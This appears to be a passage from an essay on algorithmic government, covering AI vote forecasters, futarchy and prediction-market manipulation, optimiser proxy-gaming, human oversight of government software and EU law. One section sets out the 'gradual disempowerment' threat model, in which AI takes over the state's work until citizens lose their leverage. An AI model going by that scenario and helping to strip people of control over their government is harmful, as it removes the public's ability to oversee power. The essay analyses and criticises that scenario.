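*Beyond transparency* raises a similar concern, that explanations can make the public dependent on the experts who provide them. It recommends explanations designed to help the public scrutinise those in power and work out who is responsible.

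Danaher's point about understanding is weaker against the perfect forecaster. Everyone knows that each law passed because most people would have voted for it. They wouldn't learn much more from a real referendum, because nobody records why 52% voted yes. But people can check a referendum. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, point out that the losers of a majority vote can see how they lost, which gives them a reason to accept the result. When a language model decides, the losers can't inspect how it reached its verdict or be sure that nobody tampered with it.

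After 20 years of sealed forecasts that matched the referendum results, the losing side would have good reason to trust the forecaster. If forecasts then replaced referendums, there would be no new results to check them against, and that reason would gradually weaken even if the forecaster stayed perfect. The country could keep testing the forecaster by holding a real referendum on a few questions each year, chosen at random after the forecasts are sealed.

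*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* offers a more general reply to Danaher. It traces the harm of opacity to violated rights and duties, and algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. If so, critics need a different reason to call rule by algorithm illegitimate. This reply is weaker in practice, because the ministers who decide to use algorithms have duties to the public.

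### What taking part does to people

Lazar and Manuali think that even AI representatives that worked well would undermine two democratic values. People can't develop civic virtue by leaving politics to an AI agent. If they never meet people they disagree with, they also can't change their minds by arguing with them.

Even if its forecast is perfect, the campaign forecaster gives the town its homeless shelter without making residents think any better of their new neighbours. People who never vote also have less reason to read about pensions or schools, so over time the forecaster could be predicting the votes of a less informed public. The laws could then get worse even if the forecasts stayed perfect.

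The Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that most projects that use AI to improve democracy collect people's preferences but don't form citizens. In ancient Athens, about 30,000 citizens could attend an assembly that met some 40 times a year, and most of them also spent a year on the council that ran the state. A few professional administrators would have been faster. In the 1830s the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville thought that American juries were slower than judges and made more legal mistakes, but that they taught people to take responsibility. He feared a "tutelary power", a mild government that looks after its people so thoroughly that they become timid and stop governing themselves.

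Someone could accept all this and still doubt that referendums make people better citizens. Marking a ballot paper takes a minute, and the Cosmos Institute itself complains that modern democracies already mostly collect preferences. A country that abolished referendums and had more people serve on juries and local councils might end up with better citizens. Practice in making political decisions doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The Athenian assembly voted to kill the men of Mytilene, a city that had rebelled, although it held a second debate the next day and reversed the decision.

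To teach people responsibility, a country has to give them decisions with real consequences. A mock jury teaches less than a real one because its verdict can't send anyone to prison. The Cosmos Institute thinks AI can make it easier to take part in politics, for example by putting a planning document into plain language, but can't give people the experience of sharing responsibility for a decision.

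If the algorithm is a perfect forecaster, this is a strong reason to keep voting, at least on some questions, because the laws would be no worse in the short run and might be better in the long run. It is a weaker reason if an AI makes better decisions than voters do. Tocqueville was willing to accept some legal mistakes for the sake of what juries taught, but it would be harder to justify a worse hospital to a patient on the grounds that voting is good for people's character.

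### Leaders, organisations and opponents

DeepMind researchers trained software to divide money among players in a way the players would vote for, and called their method "Democratic AI". Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh object to the name in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, because finding the policy a majority likes best is only a small part of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought voters should choose leaders and then let them lead. The political scientist Robert Dahl emphasised organisations, which bring the views of different groups into policymaking. The philosopher Chantal Mouffe thinks that politics involves conflict, emotion and identity, and that people can't and shouldn't reconcile every disagreement.

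Their criticism applies more to the name than to the experiment, since Koster and colleagues said that people should decide whether to adopt the software's proposals. But it does point to a limit of the perfect forecaster, which can predict how people would vote on a free national health service only after somebody has thought of proposing one. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that political visionaries come up with new policies because they take an active part in public life, and don't just look for a midpoint between existing opinions.

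A defender of the forecaster can reply that replacing the vote doesn't abolish parties or unions. Under a snapshot forecaster, an opposition party might even do better than it does now, because if it persuaded enough people, the law could change that week without waiting for an election. Under a campaign forecaster, the party would be much worse off. The forecast would already include the likely effect of the party's arguments, so before it made a speech, the party would learn that it had lost. Few people would join such a party, and it would have little chance to come up with new ideas.

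Forecasts also give more power to anyone who sets the order of voting, as Clara could when the council chose between roads, buses and libraries. A chair who isn't sure how the others will vote may choose the wrong order. With a perfect forecaster, she can test every order in private and use the one that produces the result she wants. Greater accuracy makes this problem worse, unless other people can also put questions to the system and everyone can see who asked what.

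### When a state needs its citizens less

This section has so far assumed that the government always obeys the forecasts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt that it would keep doing so. Elections are the most visible reason governments pay attention to citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments' need for people may matter more. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes and staff the offices, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI took over most of these roles, a government that ignored its citizens would have much less to lose.

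Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil, depend less on taxing their citizens, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. They expect the change to AI to be gradual, because states compete with one another and automation saves money. People might keep voting while ministers relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and even what the existing law was. Eventually, the important decisions could have little to do with what voters or politicians wanted.

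A government with a perfect forecaster can know exactly what people want and still refuse to give it to them. It could even use the forecasts to find out which protests would grow and stop them early. The argument also applies to countries that keep real elections, so it is a reason to worry about AI taking over the work of the state, whether or not AI replaces the vote.

The worry that AI will remove governments' reason to care about citizens rests partly on a comparison with oil wealth. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses that comparison to argue that countries should tax the use of AI before this happens. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty is exaggerated. Saudi citizens have free public health care and schools but can't vote their government out, which suggests that people can lose political power without becoming poor. The proposed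 tax would also leave the government dependent on AI rather than on its citizens, because it would fund benefits with money from AI.

Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway found large oil fields in 1969 and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong parties, unions and courts. Consistent with this, research described in *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism*, from Stanford University's research centre CDDRL, found that authoritarian rule is much easier to impose where society has little power to resist it. It is also unclear how much the state's need for workers and soldiers ever contributed to democracy. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, a forum post with the same worry about citizens losing leverage, acknowledges that there is no single accepted theory of what caused democracy.

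In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster while hardly anyone fights back. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects different outcomes in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ.

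This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth or the same everywhere. But the writers could put pressure on the studios because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when employers and governments no longer need people in this way. Resistance is therefore more likely to succeed early, while a strike can still stop the work and a government still needs soldiers who might refuse orders.

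## Whether people can set the goals and leave the means to machines

Many people who reject rule by algorithm would still let software do part of the work. König and Wenzelburger accept that evidence can show which policies serve a goal, and Sætra would leave policy to an AI if citizens kept control of basic values. Both views point to the same compromise, in which people choose the goals and machines find the means. The compromise is attractive because it leaves machines only the questions that have factual answers, but it assumes that people can separate those from questions about values.

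### Cutting road deaths by 30%

Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, and residents vote to cut that number by 30%. Hardly anyone objects to the goal. The council tells an optimiser to find the cheapest way to reach it, and the optimiser compares four plans:

| Plan | Deaths a year | Yearly cost to the city | What residents give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge €12 a day to drive | 69 | None; it earns €60 million | Poorer residents stop driving |
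| Ban drivers under 22 and over 75 | 70 | €1 million | Young and old people lose their licences |
| Put a tracker in every car and fine speeding automatically | 68 | €4 million | The police can see where everyone drives |
| Rebuild junctions and add cycle lanes | 70 | €45 million | The city has less to spend on other services |

The optimiser picks the daily charge. All four plans meet the goal, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one over another. The choice depends on how much residents care about privacy, money and fairness between rich and poor, and the vote on road deaths didn't cover any of these.

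The council could add a rule against charges that fall mainly on the poor. The optimiser would then pick the age ban. If the council ruled that out too, the optimiser would pick the trackers. By the time the optimiser proposed the new junctions, the council would have made three political decisions about means, each in response to a plan it disliked. If the first plan had taken effect automatically, the council would have learned about the problem from people who could no longer afford to drive to work.

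France had an argument of this kind after the government lowered the speed limit on most two-lane rural roads from 90 to 80 km/h in July 2018. Cerema, a state research agency, later estimated that the change saved more than 300 lives in about 20 months and added roughly one second per kilometre to journeys. Nobody wanted more deaths, but many rural drivers resented a rule made by people in Paris who could take the metro. Their anger fed into the yellow vest protests, during which vandals damaged or destroyed about 60% of the country's speed cameras. In December 2019 parliament let local authorities bring back the old limit.

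The compromise works better when the possible means differ mainly in cost and effectiveness. A city can let software time its traffic lights to reduce delays, as long as someone has decided how to weigh pedestrians' waiting time against drivers'.

### Futarchy

The most exact version of the compromise is futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) argues that democracies often adopt bad policies because they fail to use information that somebody already has. Betting markets are good at collecting such information, because anyone with information that the current price doesn't reflect can make money by trading on it. In one comparison, betting markets came closer than major national polls to the results of American presidential elections 451 times out of 596.

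Under futarchy, elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement. They might start with GDP and add health, leisure and the environment. Anyone who paid a fee could propose a policy. If traders clearly expected the policy to raise measured welfare, it would become law without a vote.

The markets rely on bets that are called off if a condition isn't met. Suppose the measure is simply road deaths, and a contract pays €1 for every death below 100 next year. In one market, people trade the contract on the condition that the city adopts a 30 km/h limit, and everyone gets their money back if it doesn't. In the other market, the trades are called off if the city does adopt the limit. A price of €35 in the first market and €15 in the second means traders expect 65 deaths with the limit and 85 without it. The city adopts the limit, which cancels the bets in the second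 market. The first market pays out when the year's deaths are known.

In Hanson's notation, a new policy N replaces the status quo Q when

E[W|N] > E[W|Q]

where W is measured welfare and E[W|N] is the market's estimate of it if N is adopted. To avoid acting on noise, Hanson suggests requiring a clear price difference in each of two consecutive weeks.

Futarchy is therefore an optimiser made of people, and Goodhart's law applies to it. Hanson accepts that traders would approve policies that inflate the measure as readily as policies that improve people's lives. He replies that businesses cope with the same problem, and that it affects any government that learns from imperfect measures. This is true, but a minister can reject a policy that only inflates the measure, whereas futarchy would adopt it automatically.

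Hanson's main protection is a second market that can veto a policy. Its traders estimate the policy's effect on welfare as representatives will define it a year later. If they expect the council to add privacy to its measure within the year, they can block the trackers now. But the veto can't protect anything that representatives are slow to notice.

The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because values and beliefs aren't so easy to separate. Hanson's own method of improving the welfare measure partly supports this. Representatives would compare two definitions of welfare by looking at real or imaginary choices and asking which definition picks the better policy. This requires them to judge the policies themselves, so their opinions about means help determine the measure. They could also cheat with a definition that gives a huge bonus to any future in which a particular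 road exists. Hanson would have courts strike down such definitions.

### Whether the prices can be trusted

Rich people might be able to buy the policies they want. Hanson replies that someone who pushes a price away from its true value offers an easy profit to everyone who trades against them, and laboratory experiments support this.

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how the defence can fail in organisations that use the price of their own cryptocurrency token as the objective. In its example, a member proposes that the organisation pay them $1 million for useless work. The proposal passes if the conditional price stays at $1.02, but each token would be worth only $0.98 if it passed, so the member buys at $1.02 and overpays by $0.04 a token. If other traders sell the member 10 million tokens, the manipulation costs $400,000 and earns $1 million. One reply is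 that traders would value the token far below $0.98, because an organisation that approves one such payment will probably approve more. The post concludes that human reviewers have to screen proposals, which gives them power over what passes.

Traders can also tamper with the outcome they bet on. According to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026), researchers found suspicious trading around five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin, and extending the bets to 15 minutes largely removed it. National welfare is much harder to manipulate than the price of bitcoin at a given moment, so this problem is probably worse for futarchy in small organisations than in countries.

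A more technical objection is that conditional prices may not show what a policy causes. Suppose the council will lower the speed limit only if secret figures show that the roads are getting more dangerous. Traders would then expect more deaths if the council lowered the limit, even though the lower limit itself saves lives.

Automatic adoption removes the council's secret reasons, but the blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. People trade contracts on each coin that pay $1 for heads, and only the coin with the higher price is tossed. Traders should pay more for B, although A is more likely to land heads, because if somebody discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, A will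 be tossed instead, and the buyers of B will get their money back.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that such prices are biased, but says this happens only when new information can arrive between the bet and the decision. He would let insiders trade, announce decisions just before making them, and include "wait" as an option whenever the timing is uncertain. These precautions matter because the bias can be large. If the toss is equally likely to come before or after the discovery, coin B would cost more even with only a 45% chance of being the good kind, and half the time people would toss it without knowing which kind it was. A government responding to floods and wars can't always choose when to decide.

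Markets also need informed traders. *Where are all the decision markets* points out that millions of people have opinions about a presidential election, but few know enough to price one company's choice of strategy. It suggests that AI forecasters could make small markets accurate at a lower cost. That seems plausible, but if most traders used the same model, they would share its mistakes and few would be left to correct them.

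### Trials of futarchy

Most of the trials have taken place in cryptocurrency organisations. In the spring of 2025 Optimism, which runs a group of such networks, had a betting market and a human council each choose five of 22 projects for grants meant to increase the money deposited on the networks. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that deposits in the market's choices grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market also picked the worst performer. The 430 forecasters, who were using play money, expected their five choices to gain about $239 million, but the gain was about $31 million.

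The market may also have picked projects that would have grown anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the grants had no statistically significant effect after accounting for each project's earlier growth. In Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the person presenting the council's next budget objected to the goal itself. The council had marked down the market's best performer for using its tokens inefficiently, but the comparison counted that project as a success for futarchy.

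A trial with real money went better. Geer (2025), in *Case Study*, reports that 29 forecasters chose which of four lending services should receive $100,000 from the Uniswap Foundation, and the winner's deposits were 11.8% above the forecast. But the forecasters were supposed to choose the service that the grant would help most, and nobody can check whether they did, because the bets on how the winner would have done without the grant were called off. Insiders also had more influence than the organisers expected.

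Some organisations already let markets decide. At MetaDAO, a proposal takes effect automatically if traders value the token at least 3% more with it than without it. Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy* reports that one proposal passed against the wishes of MetaDAO's team. Maximising a token's price is closer to running a company for its shareholders than to governing a country. Holders who dislike the result can sell their tokens, while citizens would have to emigrate. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) adds that a handful of people might set the values behind such a decision, even if a routine vote approves those values.

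### Safeguards against a bad objective

A government that uses an optimiser, with or without betting markets, can guard against particular failures. Publishing the objective can reveal value judgements in the software that nobody has debated. In 2023 the campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code that France's family benefits agency used to choose whom to investigate, and showed that a low income raised a person's risk score. But publication doesn't force a government to change anything, and campaigners had to go to court the following year.

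A government needs to measure outcomes outside the objective to find out whether a proxy has stopped tracking its goal. In the 1990s, Kentucky rewarded schools for good results on a new state test. Maths scores on that test rose about four times as much as the state's scores on a national test without rewards. The national test revealed the problem, but that wasn't enough to solve it. Amsterdam's pilot did better because the city was willing to drop its model when the results were bad.

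Another safeguard is to limit how hard the system optimises. In the earlier search through 1,000 policies, where a rare data fault could inflate a score, adopting the highest scorer gave an average true value of about 0.97. Choosing at random among the ten highest scorers would give about 1.7, because the choice would usually avoid one with an inflated score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor analysed this kind of method, called quantilisation, in 2016. The evidence for it is mathematical, and voters might not accept a lottery. A city could instead limit how much any service's budget may fall in a year. This would give people time to object before the last youth club closes, but it would also slow good changes.

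Expiry dates are meant to stop a government from pursuing an objective after the reasons for it have gone, but they work only if legislators are willing to let the law lapse. In 2001 the US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

Appeals can correct individual mistakes without fixing the system that makes them. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly claimed debts from more than 400,000 welfare recipients by averaging their yearly income over two-week periods. In 2017 a tribunal member found that this averaging was not a proper basis for a debt. The government did not appeal the decision, but it continued the scheme until a federal court case in 2019. An appeals process therefore needs a rule that suspends the system for everyone after enough successful appeals.

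Citizens' assemblies, groups of randomly chosen people who study an issue and make recommendations, could set and revise the goals. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country replace its near-total ban on abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum a year later. France's climate convention did almost the opposite of what the compromise proposes, because the government set the goal, a 40% cut in emissions in a spirit of social justice, and asked 150 citizens to find the means. President Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected several, including a lower speed limit on motorways. Ordinary people can evidently work on means as well as goals, but an assembly that only advises cannot force a government to adopt its proposals.

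### Human sign-off

The most common safeguard is to have an official approve what the software recommends. From 2014 to 2019 Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Some lacked the time, and some feared trouble with their supervisors.

People don't always defer to computers. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more often than the same advice from a human expert. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault caused child-welfare software to display some wrong risk scores, and staff overruled the wrong scores more often than the right ones. They had other information about the families, which helped them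 notice when a score didn't fit.

The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies require. He also warned that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look safe. Oversight seems to work best when officials have their own information, enough time, and no reason to fear disagreeing. A minister who approves the one budget that software picked out of millions has little independent information to judge it by.

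### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. A token human signature may not be enough to avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

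Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned practices including certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. It classes many other government uses as high-risk, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. These systems require effective oversight by people who know about automation bias and can override the output. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them, and people can ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as welfare. Wherever a delay applies, a person refused a benefit by software has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

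Neither law deals directly with policy choices. Article 22 protects individuals from decisions about them, so it doesn't cover a rule like a speed limit, which applies to everybody. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software meant to influence how people vote, but not software that picks a tax rate. The limits on delegating policy choices come mainly from national constitutions. Albania's Constitutional Court, for example, held that a technological tool cannot hold public powers.

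### Putting contestability first

Contestability is the practical ability of people affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. In *Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, Staunæs proposes that contestability should outrank almost every other aim. The proposal is more rigorous than its origin suggests. It grew out of a 2025 meeting of AI "politicians" at an art gallery in Denmark, which included a version of Matsuda's AI mayor.

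Staunæs treats any way of governing, from a parliament to an AI, as an algorithm and compares algorithms in a fixed order:

1. The algorithm must keep the climate, power grids, courts, schools and other foundations of shared life above a minimum level. One that fails doesn't count as democratic at all.
2. Among those that pass, the more contestable algorithm is always better.
3. If two are equally contestable, the better one gives a say to more of those whom the system already tracks or classifies but doesn't recognise.

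Staunæs avoids combining these conditions into one score because whoever chose the weights would be the real ruler. The first condition is only a minimum because a government that maximised safety could justify taking away any freedom for a tiny reduction in risk. Openness alone doesn't make a system contestable. If a government publishes the code behind a welfare budget but provides no appeals process, people can understand it but not change it. Even a system that perfectly carries out its designers' wishes scores zero on contestability if the people it governs can't alter it.

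This ranking would rule out the perfect forecaster if citizens had no way to remove it. It would also lead the council to ask first which of the road-safety plans residents could most easily challenge and undo.

A strict order allows no trade-offs. Suppose one road-safety system scores 0.80 for contestability and leads to 60 deaths a year, while another scores 0.81 and leads to 95. If both pass the first condition, the second counts as more democratic, despite 35 more deaths a year. Staunæs suggests margins for measurement error, which would make scores this close a tie, but the problem would return with a wider gap. A government could also raise its score by creating appeal forms that nobody uses. Staunæs doesn't claim to have overcome Goodhart's law, but replies that people must also be able to challenge the measures.

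A more modest rule would also set a minimum for contestability. No system could make binding policy choices unless people had a tested way to stop it and reverse what it had done. Above that minimum, people could weigh further contestability against lives, money and time. The rule would allow software to time traffic lights, which the city can reset overnight. A system that closes hospitals would be much less likely to pass, because a council can reverse the decision in an afternoon but may need years to rebuild the hospital and find the staff.
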